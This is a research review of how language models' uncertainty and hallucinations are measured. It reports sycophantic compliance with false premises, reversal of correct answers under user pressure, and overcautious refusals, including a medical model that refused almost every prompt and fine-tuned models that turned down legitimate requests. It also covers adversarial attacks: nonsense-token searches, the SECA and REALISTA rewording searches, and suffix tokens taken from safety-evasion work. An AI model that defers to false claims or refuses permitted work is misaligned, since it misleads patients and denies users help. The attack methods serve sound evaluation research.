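SPUQ came sixth among the 11 methods that compare sampled answers, and Inv-Entropy came last. They were the two best of the 11 on TriviaQA but the two worst on CoQA. CoQA's questions are part of a conversation and often depend on earlier turns, as in "What did he do next?", so rewording them may be more likely to distort them. The CoQA figures are also less certain, because GPT-5 mini got about 95% of the questions right, which left only about 25 wrong answers for calculating AUROC.

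The test may understate how well Inv-Entropy performs. Wang and Zhang describe a version with one answer per rewording, whereas Song and colleagues sample several.

Asking the model for its confidence five times and combining the results beat both rewording methods on all three datasets. The highest average AUROC, 0.826, came from SteerConf, which varies the instructions instead of the question. It asks for an answer and a stated confidence under prompts that push the model to be more cautious or more confident. It then multiplies the average stated confidence, the share of runs that gave the most common answer, and a factor that falls as the stated confidence varies more. If the average is 0.8, four of five answers agree, and the factor is 0.8, the result is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. SteerConf may choose a different final answer, so its AUROC isn't strictly comparable with those of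 methods that all score the same answer.

Wang and Zhang did not report SPUQ or Inv-Entropy on their fourth dataset, TruthfulQA, which they used in its multiple-choice form.

### Paraphrases that settle an ambiguity

Some questions have more than one reasonable reading. "How old was Marie Curie when she won the Nobel Prize?" could refer to either of her two prizes, but a language model may paraphrase it as "What was Marie Curie's age when she received her first Nobel Prize?" If every paraphrase specifies the first prize, the answers will agree on 36 and the tester won't see that the user might have meant the second. If some paraphrases specify the second prize instead, the answers will disagree even though each one is right for the question asked.

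In *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (October 2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues tried to detect ambiguous questions, so AUROC here measures how well a method separates ambiguous questions from clear ones instead of wrong answers from right ones. They wanted rewordings that require no understanding of the question, so they used fixed rules that swap a word for a dictionary synonym, turn "Who's" into "Who is", replace "Who" with "Which person" or add an opening such as "Hey so". A second version uses the model's internal signals to find the words that most affect its output, then changes only those words.

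The second version reached an AUROC of 0.708 with the small model Qwen2.5-VL 3B on AQuA, a set of questions about images, while free paraphrasing by a language model reached 0.637. Sampling answers to the unchanged question reached 0.644, so paraphrasing was no better than leaving the question alone. Paraphrasing also lowered the measured uncertainty on ambiguous questions below its level without rewording, which fits the explanation that the paraphrases had removed the ambiguity.

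That comparison varies more than one factor, because the two methods also differ in which words they alter and how much. Chen and colleagues ran a more closely matched test in which either a program or a language model applied the same rules.

| Dataset | Rules applied by a program | Rules applied by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| ABG-CoQA (conversations) | 0.615 | 0.598 |
| AmbigQA (general knowledge) | 0.630 | 0.617 |
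| AQuA (images) | 0.755 | 0.715 |
| VQ-FA (images) | 0.563 | 0.538 |

The program did better every time, but by only 0.013 to 0.040. ABG-CoQA had 200 questions, so its gap could easily be chance. The evidence that language models remove ambiguity is therefore consistent, but the fall from 0.708 to 0.637 greatly overstates the effect of who applies the rules.

Even rule-based rewording is a weak detector of ambiguous questions. With Gemma 3 27B on AQuA, it missed 164 of 540 and wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear ones. In many of the misses, the model kept choosing the same object in the image. Of the false alarms, 22 were counting questions, which were probably hard for the model rather than ambiguous. A tester can't tell from disagreement between answers alone whether the question or the model caused it.

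### How a faulty paraphrase causes a false alarm

A paraphrase can also change the meaning of a clear question. Suppose a model answers 44 to the Curie question and to three good paraphrases of it. A fourth paraphrase drops "second", and the model answers 36, which is a reasonable answer to the reworded question. With equal weights, SPUQ's confidence in 44 falls from 1 to 0.75. A system that abstains below 0.8 would withhold a correct answer.

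SPUQ weights paraphrases by their similarity to the original, which helps limit this damage when a bad paraphrase looks very different but can increase it when a small edit changes the answer. For example, a faulty paraphrase that drops one word might have a weight of 0.9, while three good but freer paraphrases have 0.7 each. The confidence is then 2.1/3.0, or 0.70.

A tester can reduce false alarms by having a person or another model check whether each paraphrase has the same answer as the original. Neither check is perfect, and both take extra work. Drawing rewordings at random at least avoids favouring faulty ones, as a search for wordings that change the answer might.

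### Averaging over paraphrases with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) combine this method with paraphrasing for multiple-choice questions.

The tester starts with calibration questions whose answers are known and scores each option as 1 minus its estimated probability. With 19 calibration questions and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 18th lowest score among the correct options. For a new question, the set includes every option that scores no higher than the threshold. If the new question is like the other 19, the score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of 20 places in the ranking. The correct option therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of ranking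 in the first 18 places and being included in the set.

Xin and colleagues average each option's score over six paraphrases. Suppose the threshold is 0.65 and the option 44 gets probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7 under three paraphrases of the Curie question. With the second paraphrase alone, 44 would score 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and be left out. Its average score over the three is 0.4, so it is kept.

The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so coverage can fall below 90% for a particular question or topic. It also does not limit the size of the sets, so a set can include the right answer simply by listing every option, which is no help to the user.

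#### When the guarantee holds

The calibration questions and the new question must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no statistical information. The tester must also fix the scoring method beforehand, using other data. The guarantee then holds if all the questions keep their original wording, or if the same process rewords all of them. It holds even if some of the six paraphrases are faulty, because the calibration questions are subject to the same faults. Faulty paraphrases tend to make the sets larger.

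Rewording only the new questions breaks the match with the calibration questions. Xin and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if paraphrasing a paraphrase produces the same wordings, with the same probabilities, as paraphrasing the original. Real paraphrasing probably won't meet this condition exactly, since the second rewording can't reliably restore a detail lost in the first. If the two sets of probabilities differ by at most ε on average, coverage with m paraphrases can change by at most mε. With six paraphrases and a 90% target, coverage could fall to 84% if ε is 0.01, and the bound allows it to fall to zero if ε is 0.15.

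Xin and colleagues say they have not shown that their paraphrasing process meets either version of the condition. In a check on Qwen3 8B averaged over three runs, rewording only the test questions gave coverage of 85.5% on MMLU and between 87.6% and 93.1% on four other datasets. In their main results, the same kind of rewording gave 92.1% on MMLU, so coverage seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

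#### How much the paraphrases contribute

Most of the method's advantage comes from a small classifier that estimates the options' probabilities from the language model's internal representations. On reworded test questions, the average set had 2.89 options with the language model's own probabilities and 1.37 with the classifier's. Training the classifier on paraphrases as well reduced this to 1.36, and averaging over six paraphrases reduced it to 1.33.

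Averaging over paraphrases had a clearer effect on stability, cutting the mean number of options that entered or left the set after a rewording from 0.203 to 0.171. With the model's own probabilities, however, averaging raised that number from 0.356 to 0.579 and lowered coverage from 91.4% to 86.1%, so averaging alone is not a safe improvement.

### The cost in model calls

SPUQ with five paraphrases takes seven calls, one to write the paraphrases and six to answer the original and its paraphrases. Inv-Entropy takes more because it asks each version several times. With the original and four rewordings, each answered five times, it takes 25 calls, not counting any used to write the rewordings. Running the calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. Rule-based rewording removes the paraphrasing call, but the model still has to answer every version.

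With Qwen3 8B, the full method of Xin and colleagues took 22.7 to 83.4 times as long as a single pass through the model. Writing the paraphrases accounted for 67% to 97% of that time. If the paraphrases are stored, later scoring takes almost no extra time, but only when the same question comes up again.

For a developer with a small budget, stated confidence may be the better choice. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, asking once for a candidate list did almost as well as SPUQ, which required generating rewordings and answering five versions of each question.

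## Searching for rewordings that make a model hallucinate

In an adversarial test, a program searches for wordings that mislead the model, which a tester who rewords a question five times at random may miss. The program generates many versions of the prompt, measures how likely each one is to produce a wrong answer, and creates new versions from the most misleading ones.

### Nonsense strings

Early searches allowed prompts that made no sense. In *LLM Lies*, Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) took simple questions that a model answered correctly, wrote a false answer to each and searched for a prompt that would produce it. Their program calculated which single-token replacements would most raise the probability of the false answer, tried a batch of them, kept the best and repeated. One version edited the original question and could replace only a limited number of tokens, while the other started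 from random tokens and ignored meaning. Given the prompt "Elect doncmaz Howard pourvisor American party result South resulted turnoathon", the small open model Vicuna 7B replied that Donald Trump had won the 2020 US presidential election.

Edited questions produced the chosen falsehood 92.3% of the time on Vicuna and 53.8% on Llama 2 7B. Strings built from random tokens did so 80.8% and 30.8% of the time. On Llama 2, the success rate rose from 23.1% with 10-token strings to 65.4% with 30-token strings. All these figures are multiples of 1/26, so the test probably used only 26 questions.

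Yao and colleagues concluded that hallucinations may be another form of adversarial example. The term comes from image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a program mislabel a picture. They support the comparison with a proof that the right change to the input can make an attention block output anything. However, the proof replaces the representation of every token with that of the desired one. This is a large change, so it is unsurprising that the output can change completely.

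These attacks reveal little about ordinary use, because nobody types nonsense strings and they have no correct answer. Even the edited questions were badly garbled. The one about the founder of Apple contained the word "Barry", and the false answer it was meant to produce was Barry Diller. Another, about the start of the Second World War, had "where" instead of "when". As a defence, Yao and colleagues tried refusing any prompt that left the model too uncertain about the first token of its answer. At a threshold that let every ordinary question through, this stopped 46.1% of the nonsense strings and 61.5% of the edited questions.

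### SECA, a search that has to keep the meaning

*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts that make a model hallucinate and that a person might plausibly write. It rules out gibberish, instructions such as "Respond falsely", and edits that change the question. For example, if the original asks for p in 24 = 2p, the new version can't ask for p in 24 = 3p, because 8 would then be the correct answer. An acceptable rewording is "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?"

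They write the search as a constrained optimisation problem. If x₀ is the original question, x is a rewording and y* is a chosen wrong answer,

> maximise log P(y* | x), provided that x means the same as x₀ and reads as natural language.

The questions are multiple-choice, so y* is a single letter. Liang and colleagues use the wrong option that the model already considers most likely.

A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, checks the first constraint by comparing each rewording with the original. It accepts the rewording only if each question implies the other, nothing is added, nothing essential is missing, and the meaning and the correct answer are the same. The search doesn't check the second constraint. Rewordings are assumed to be natural because a language model wrote them.

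In each round, GPT-4.1 Nano proposes three rewordings of each of three current candidates. The program scores each rewording by the probability that the target model assigns to the wrong letter. It drops any that do not beat the best score so far, and the checker examines the rest. Scoring comes first because the checker is the more expensive model. The three highest-scoring wordings that remain become the candidates for the next round. With at most 30 rounds, the search can try up to 3 × 3 × 30 = 270 rewordings of a question.

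The table illustrates one round with the Curie question, using invented probabilities. The options are 36, 40, 43 and 44, and the target is 36.

| Wording | Probability of 36 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| How old did Marie Curie turn in the year she won her second Nobel Prize? | 2% | Original |
| What age did Marie Curie reach in the year of her second Nobel Prize? | 1% | Dropped, less harmful than the original |
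| In the year Marie Curie became a Nobel laureate for the second time, what age did she reach? | 6% | Kept |
| What age did Marie Curie reach in the year of her Nobel Prize? | 55% | Rejected by the checker, because "second" is missing |

The search needs the target model's probabilities but not its internal workings, so it also works on commercial models that report probabilities. It depends on the model choosing a letter before giving its reasons, so the prompt ends with "The correct answer is option:". In one example, the reworded question about p led a model to choose 8 and then write false arithmetic to justify the choice.

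### Attack success rates

The attack success rate is the share of questions for which at least one of K attempts produces a hallucination:

> attack success rate = (number of questions with at least one hallucination in K attempts) / N

In the SECA tests, each attempt is a new answer sampled at temperature 1. An attempt counts as a hallucination if the model chooses a wrong option and GPT-4.1 classifies the explanation as false or unfaithful to the prompt.

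Liang and colleagues selected 347 MMLU questions from 16 subjects. They kept a question only if all seven target models gave the correct option the highest probability. Their main comparison used 218 questions and three of the models, with 30 attempts per question. It also included an automated search for meaningless tokens, a method other researchers had developed to evade safety training.

| Model | Original question | Meaningless tokens | SECA |
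|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.2% | 6.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 9.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.2% | 0.6% | 36.9% |

The search for meaningless tokens was less effective at making the model hallucinate than leaving the question unchanged. Liang and colleagues explain that adding gibberish at the start made the chosen wrong letter much less likely, and that the search never brought its probability back to the original level.

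A model can hallucinate on the original questions even after passing the filter meant to select questions it answers correctly, because the filter only requires the correct option to be the most likely one, and sampling at temperature 1 sometimes picks another. A model with a 3% chance of hallucinating on each attempt has a 60% chance of doing so at least once in 30 attempts. The two Llama models had such small chances of error on many questions, while Qwen2.5 7B's chances were usually smaller still.

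Using results from a single attempt removes most of this effect. The next table covers all seven models and gives the unweighted average of the rates for the 16 subjects.

| Model | Original, 1 attempt | SECA, 1 attempt | Original, 30 attempts | SECA, 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.4% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6% | 28.8% | 55.8% | 82.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | under 1% | 6.3% | 10.5% | 46.6% |
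| Qwen2.5 7B | under 1% | 16.9% | 6.5% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | under 1% | 13.2% | 1.9% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | under 1% | 18.1% | 1.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | under 1% | 24.5% | 5.0% | 34.6% |

With SECA's rewordings, GPT-4o mini failed on 18.1% of questions on the first attempt and on 27.6% within 30 attempts. If every question had the same 18.1% chance of failing, 30 attempts would have produced a failure on 99.7% of them. SECA must therefore have left most questions almost unaffected and made the model fail on a few nearly every time, and repeated sampling would rarely expose those errors.

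A smaller test on GPT-4, with only about six or seven questions per subject, shows the same pattern more strongly. The attack's average success rate was 28.5% with one attempt and 33.6% with 30. In computer science, the rates were 85% and 86%. A reliable failure could mean that the wording misleads the model, or that the rewording changed the question and the model correctly answered the new one.

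Ordinary rewordings seem to do much less damage than SECA's, each of which is picked from up to 270 wordings. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrases not selected for causing errors. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points. Results on individual questions were less stable. For some models, the most common result across the wordings differed from the result on the original wording for more than a fifth of the questions.

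### The questions and wordings most affected

SECA tended to work better on subjects that require reasoning than on those that mainly require recall. With 30 attempts, it succeeded against GPT-4o mini on 46% of questions in mathematics, college physics and clinical knowledge, but on only 11% in philosophy and 7% in international law. Against GPT-4.1 Nano, it succeeded on 61% of mathematics questions and 7% of machine learning questions.

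The pattern has exceptions. Qwen2.5 7B failed on 60% of college physics questions but only 18% of mathematics questions. GPT-4.1 Nano's mathematics result is also less striking because the model hallucinated on 39% of those questions in their original wording. With about 22 questions per subject on average, differences of 10 or even 20 percentage points between subjects could be due to chance.

The rewordings that caused hallucinations were generally longer than the originals and used a more varied vocabulary. Liang and colleagues suggest that elaborate phrasing may obscure a question's meaning. Their evidence for this is weak, because they told the model that proposed the rewordings to write in styles such as "creative", "sophisticated" and "linguistically rich". Its rewordings would probably be longer and more varied whether or not they caused hallucinations. A better test would compare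 the rewordings that caused hallucinations with those from the same search that did not.

### Whether the meaning stays the same

Liang and colleagues report that SECA's prompts had a semantic equivalence error of 0.00, so by this measure every prompt kept the original meaning. But they measured the error with the same checker that filtered the prompts during the search. A rewording that the checker wrongly accepted the first time would normally pass again, so the error was bound to be close to zero.

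They also compared the checker with two human annotators. One agreed with only 77% of the rewordings that the checker had accepted, and the other with 68%. The published scores fit a sample of 52 pairs in which the checker accepted 31, and the annotators rejected 7 and 10 of those. The checker never rejected a pair that an annotator considered equivalent, so its only mistakes were accepting rewordings it should have rejected, which helps an attack succeed.

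If the same share of SECA's successes against Qwen2.5 7B were invalid, its success rate would fall from 36.9% to between 25% and 29%. That is still well above the 10.2% for the original questions, so faulty rewordings probably don't explain the whole effect.

The true share of invalid attacks could be higher, however, because the search favours the rewordings most likely to be faulty. Dropping "second" from the Curie question raises the probability of 36 far more than any paraphrase that keeps the meaning would. If 4% of 270 rewordings change the meaning and the checker misses a quarter of those, about three faulty versions get through, and any one of them is enough for the search to produce an invalid attack.

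Small changes can also build up over many rounds. Liang and colleagues print a series of candidates that begins with "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" and ends by asking which "historical plant" is the ancestor of modern maize. The answer is probably still the same plant, but without the word "wild" the last question is less specific, and a model could reasonably name an early cultivated variety.

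Faghih and colleagues had better results with the same checking model, GPT-4.1 mini. They added a second model that tested whether each question implied the other, and human annotators agreed with the outcome on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs. The second check may account for the difference. Another likely reason is that they did not search for paraphrases that caused errors, so their selection did not favour faulty ones.

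A search for rewordings tends to change the task if it isn't required to keep the prompt's meaning. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026), an editing model repeatedly revised prompts to induce hallucinations. Its most frequent strategies were to shrink the context and to remove instructions to verify claims. It also asked for details that the source didn't support. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was the editor, 15 of the 24 rewrites that asked for unsupported details contained the word "elaborate". A model that responds by inventing details has hallucinated, but this isn't evidence that it is sensitive to wording.

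### Open-ended answers from a supplied text

SECA targets a single letter, but an open-ended answer can be wrong in many ways. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) extends the method to questions about a supplied text. The attacker can reword the question but can't change the text, so any change in the answer comes from how the model handles the question rather than from a search engine finding different documents.

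When Sharma and colleagues had access to the model's probabilities, they searched for rewordings that made the reply "Unable to answer" more likely. When they didn't, they used a judging model to mark each answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicted the text or invented specific details, and favoured the wordings whose answers failed the most. All the target models ran at temperature 0, so random sampling had almost no effect on the results.

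They define the attack success rate slightly differently from Liang and colleagues, as the share of originally faithful answers that became unfaithful after a rewording judged to be equivalent. The tests covered financial filings (FailSafeQA), general topics (ANAH-v2) and passages containing deliberate falsehoods (FaithEval).

Across five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the extended SECA with access to probabilities succeeded on 14.6% to 55.3% of the financial questions, 18.6% to 31.2% of the general ones and 34.6% to 60.7% of those with false passages. The next table gives the results without access to probabilities, for models that Sharma and colleagues reached through an online interface.

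| Model | Financial filings | General topics | False passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.0% | 14.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 25.0% | 22.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.0% | 24.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5 chat | 16.3% | 10.0% | 56.8% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 57.1% |

Knowing the probabilities did not appear essential, but the two groups contain different models, so they can't be compared directly. The samples were also small. Sharma and colleagues report 100 examples per test, but every accuracy they give for these five models is a multiple of 2%, which suggests they used 50. With 50 questions, the margin of error can reach about 14 percentage points.

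The high rates for false passages depend on the conflict policy, the rule about which source takes precedence. In one case, the passage states that a facial tumour disease in Tasmanian devils is non-infectious, and MiniMax M2.1 at first repeated this. After another attack method reworded the question, the model called the disease a transmissible cancer. That is true, but under the test's policy the passage takes precedence. The rewording also changed what the question asked for, from the best description to a "specific, modern biological classification".

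#### Refusals counted as hallucinations

Many of the successful attacks did not make the model invent anything. Sharma and colleagues had another model label each failure, allowing more than one label. The table shows the labels for the two versions of SECA.

| Type of failure | With probabilities | Without probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained, hedged or said the text was insufficient | 56.4% | 22.7% |
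| Misread the text | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| Drew an invalid conclusion | 17.6% | 28.7% |
| Did not do the task as asked | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Added unsupported or invented content | 5.9% | 10.7% |

Abstentions are common in the first column because the search was designed to produce them. A model that claims the answer is missing from a text that contains it has misrepresented the text, so calling this a hallucination is defensible. For a user, though, a needless refusal is very different from an invented figure in a financial report. The second column adds up to only 80.8%, so at least 19% of those failures fitted none of the five descriptions.

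Some refusals also look like reasonable responses to a changed question. One original question asks who the competitors of Hercules Capital are, and a model answered with the types of firm listed in the filing. The rewording asks which companies compete with it "and belong to the same industry". The excerpt gives categories such as venture debt funds but names no companies, so replying that the text doesn't provide the answer is defensible. Another rewording changed the "initial suspected cause" of an earthquake to the "leading theory", although according to the passage the suspected cause changed within days.

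Other examples are harder to excuse. GPT-5 nano gave five subsidiaries when asked to list all those of a bank's parent company, but three when asked what the subsidiary companies were according to the same filing.

#### Checking the meaning again

Sharma and colleagues tested their judging model on 150 examples. One annotator agreed with 82% of the rewordings it had accepted as equivalent and the other with 89%, which is better than the result for SECA's original checker. People also find equivalence hard to judge, and the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.63 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect. They agreed more about hallucination, with a kappa of 0.79.

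A separate experiment shows how much a loose check of meaning can inflate an attack's success rate. The attack replaced individual words and kept any version whose numerical representation was close enough to the original's. With the loosest limit on closeness, it appeared to succeed on every question for two small models, but the stricter test of meaning reduced the success rates to 6.7% and 15.4%. With the tightest limit, the stricter test reduced them from 80% and 83% to 20% and 17%.

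The most effective method on most of the open models left the question intact and added up to three tokens at the end. Sharma and colleagues adapted it from research on evading safety training, and it succeeded on as many as 81.5% of questions. In one case, adding the letter "A" after a question made Llama 3.2 1B write a list of options and choose a wrong one. The researchers count the altered question as equivalent to the original because the added tokens carry no information. A person would probably take the letter for a typing error, so the result exposes a weakness, but the addition is closer to the nonsense strings of 2023 than to a rewording of the question.

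### Reasoning models

SECA does not transfer easily to models that reason at length before answering. It scores a rewording by the probability of a wrong answer letter at a known position, but the position of a reasoning model's answer can vary by thousands of tokens. Liang and colleagues did not test any reasoning models. Sharma and colleagues describe the models they targeted as smaller, non-reasoning models and leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

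*REALISTA* (2026), a follow-up to SECA, reports successful attacks on large reasoning models that write free-form answers, where earlier realistic attacks had failed. The method first collects valid rewordings of a question and represents each one as a direction of change inside a model. It then searches for a mixture of these directions that causes hallucination and turns the result back into text. If one rewording of the Curie question replaces "won" with "received" and another moves the year to the front, a mixture might make both changes, or make one of them only partly.

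This gives the search many more wordings to choose from than a list of complete paraphrases. *REALISTA* provides evidence that reasoning before answering does not fully protect a model from harmful rewordings. But a mixture of two valid rewordings may not be valid, so REALISTA's success rates depend as much as SECA's on the check that meaning is preserved.

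## Planting false or irrelevant details in a prompt

Planting a falsehood adds an error to the prompt, whereas shuffling and rewording are meant to keep its content the same. Following the prompt closely is usually safe for a model, but in this test the model fails if it repeats the falsehood.

To detect errors caused by a false detail planted in the prompt, the tester has to know which detail is false and look for its influence on the answer. Running the prompt again doesn't expose these errors, since a model can rely on the false detail every time.

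Hallucinations are easiest to detect when the planted detail names something that doesn't exist, because any substantive account of it is unsupported and nobody has to look up the right answer. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named a non-existent entity. They object to counting all hallucinations equally, because a clinician who acts on a made-up treatment protocol can do more harm than one who is given a made-up citation.

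### Fabricated tests, signs and conditions

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), a team led from Mount Sinai in New York, ran a larger test of this kind in *Multi-model assurance analysis*. They created 300 simulated patient cases, checked by doctors, each with one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". The team counted an answer as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the fabricated detail.

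The cases came in short and long versions with the same medical content. Six models answered under three conditions: default settings, a prompt with a warning, and temperature 0. This produced 5,400 outputs, 300 per model under each condition, so the 300 cases probably include both versions.

Models elaborated on the fabricated detail in 66% of cases on average. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 53%. Omar and colleagues report a range of 50% to 82% across models and prompting methods, but that range can't include results with the warning, which brought GPT-4o's rate far below 50%. Medical Economics (2025) reports a highest rate of 83% without safeguards.

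Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference. Lowering it can't help if the most likely continuation treats the invented test as real. The result suggests that many of these errors are persistent, although the average error rate could stay the same even if different cases failed each time. The models were slightly more likely to hallucinate on the short versions, perhaps because the fabricated detail made up more of the text.

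In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) inserted one fabricated detail into standard clinical cases. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. If each model had about 300 runs, as in the earlier study, a difference of 12 percentage points is unlikely to be chance.

### False claims in doctors' notes and on Reddit

In 2026, the Mount Sinai group published a benchmark in *The Lancet Digital Health* that asked models to find false claims. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, it covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives nine models and more than a million prompts, which may refer to only part of the work.) The false claims came from three places:

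- real hospital discharge notes, each with one false recommendation that two doctors had inserted
- 140 examples of health misinformation that doctors selected from more than 760 posts on public forums
- simulated cases that doctors had checked.

The benchmark is less varied than its size suggests. Each model received about 170,000 prompts, but these repeated each claim many times with different framings and wordings, so the results for forum posts depend on just 140 claims.

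The basic prompt asked the model to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information. Other prompts attached one of ten logical fallacies to the same claim. For example, an appeal to popularity used the sentence "The following statement is supported by many people". The table gives the share of false claims the models accepted, averaged over all the material. The two exact figures come from Medical Brief.

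| Argument attached to the false claim | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| None | Almost a third |
| Appeal to popularity (many people support it) | About an eighth |
| Slippery slope (ignoring it could have serious consequences) | 33.9% |
| Appeal to authority (a senior clinician confirms it) | 34.6% |

Most of the fallacies either made models more sceptical or had little effect. Models may treat a weak argument as a sign that something is wrong with the claim. The prompts also included a question about faulty reasoning, which could have made the models more suspicious, but general suspicion can't explain why appeals to popularity and to authority had opposite effects.

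The source of the text seemed to matter much more. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes and 8.9% of those from Reddit. He suggests that models have learned to accept claims more readily from clinical writing than from internet forums. But the two sets contained different claims. The discharge notes included advice to drink cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed oesophagus and to avoid citrus before laboratory tests, while one of the forum claims was about rectal garlic. Models may have rejected the forum claims because they were stranger or because other websites had already debunked them. A fair comparison would put the same claim in both kinds of text.

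The fallacy prompts do keep the claim the same, and in them a senior clinician's support raised acceptance by at most a few percentage points. This is much weaker evidence of deference to authority than the gap between discharge notes and Reddit appears to be.

Larger models generally did better. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, and those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%. *Large language models and misinformation*, a commentary from *The Lancet* reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, reports that models trained specifically for medicine did consistently worse than general ones. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt, so a test that didn't count refusals separately would have ranked it first.

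GPT-4o's 10.6% is far below its 53% in the 2025 test with fabricated details. The two studies used different material, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the later benchmark included an instruction to look for false information, while the earlier one, at default settings, did not.

### Warning the model

Both studies of fabricated details also tested a warning. HealthDay describes the one in the 2025 study as a one-line caution. A related experiment, also led by Mount Sinai, tried short safety reminders on 20 models that had received prepared clinical instructions. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that 19 of the 20 made fewer potentially harmful choices. The experiment didn't test planted falsehoods, but it shows that a general reminder can help across many models.

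| Test | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated detail, average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| Fabricated detail, GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| Fabricated detail, GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |
| Potentially harmful choice, 20 models | 16.6% | 10.1% |

GPT-5 was more likely than GPT-4o to accept a fabricated detail when the prompt contained no warning, but much less likely when it did. A tester who ran only the default prompt would conclude that GPT-5 was worse at recognising false medical details. The results with a warning suggest that it was better at recognising them but didn't do so unless warned.

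These rates don't show whether a warned model can tell false details from real ones. A model that objected to every unfamiliar term would score very well on cases that all contain a fabrication, but it would also reject a rare test that a patient had really taken. A tester can check for this by giving the model the same warning with cases that contain a rare but real detail, and counting how often it wrongly objects.

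Even with a general warning, the six models from 2025 elaborated on the fabricated detail in 44% of cases on average, so a hospital could not rely on the warning alone.

### Ignorance, deference or reasonable trust

A model might accept a false detail because it lacks the information to identify the detail as false. This explanation is hard to rule out for an invented blood test, since no model's training data covers every real test and new ones appear all the time. It also fits the better results of larger models, which usually store more facts.

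*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) removed much of this uncertainty by using facts that the models already knew. Many drugs have both a brand name and a generic name, and the team's earlier work had found that all five of their models could match the two almost perfectly. The new prompts treated the two names as different drugs. One example is a request to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. The correct response is to point out that they are the same drug.

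The researchers made 50 such requests, first with no guidance and then with two hints. One hint told the model that it could reject the request, and the other drew its attention to the facts about the two names. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graded the responses, and people checked its grading.

| Model | Rejected with no hints | Rejected with both hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 94% |
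| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 92% |

Permission to reject requests alone raised the rejection rate to 64% for GPT-4 and 62% for GPT-4o, but made little difference to the two Llama models. The permission contained no medical information, so ignorance can't explain why the two GPT models had complied before. Chen and colleagues call this compliance sycophancy, which they define as going along with a user's mistaken belief when the model demonstrably has the correct information.

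With both hints, the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, instead rejected 66% of the requests without giving the correct reason, up from 2% at the start. Such a refusal avoids spreading a falsehood but leaves the user believing that the two drugs are different. A test that counts only refusals would score it the same as one that corrects the user.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 300 illogical requests, each paired with a clear rejection. On requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, GPT-4o mini's rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama 3 8B's from 30% to 99%. GPT-4o mini gave the correct reason 79% of the time and Llama 70%. The training also worked on requests that treated two names for the same singer, writer or place as if they referred to different ones.

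The fine-tuned models complied with only 15 and 12 of 20 legitimate requests, respectively. This is a substantial drawback, although the sample is too small to measure the refusal rate precisely. Chen and colleagues consider the balance reasonable because the models explained each refusal and their scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

Models also defer to users when answering questions about images. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes EchoBench, a test in which a confident user asks a model to confirm a wrong answer about a medical image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the proprietary systems, reversed a correct answer in 45.98% of the adversarial trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 59.15%. Some models built for medicine exceeded 95%, partly because they failed to follow instructions at all. Users who presented themselves as senior doctors were most successful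 at getting models to agree. The model had already answered correctly in these trials, so a reversal is better evidence of deference than a single wrong answer.

Accepting what the prompt contains can also be reasonable, since a model can't examine the patient and would be useless if it questioned every blood pressure reading. The right conflict policy depends on the task. If a doctor asks for a summary of a discharge note that recommends cold milk, a summary that attributes the advice to the note is faithful. But a model that recommends cold milk to a patient who asks what to do about the bleeding is giving false medical advice. The 2026 benchmark made its policy explicit by asking the model to identify false information, so the failures there can't be excused as reasonable trust. Such trust may explain some of the 2025 failures at default settings.

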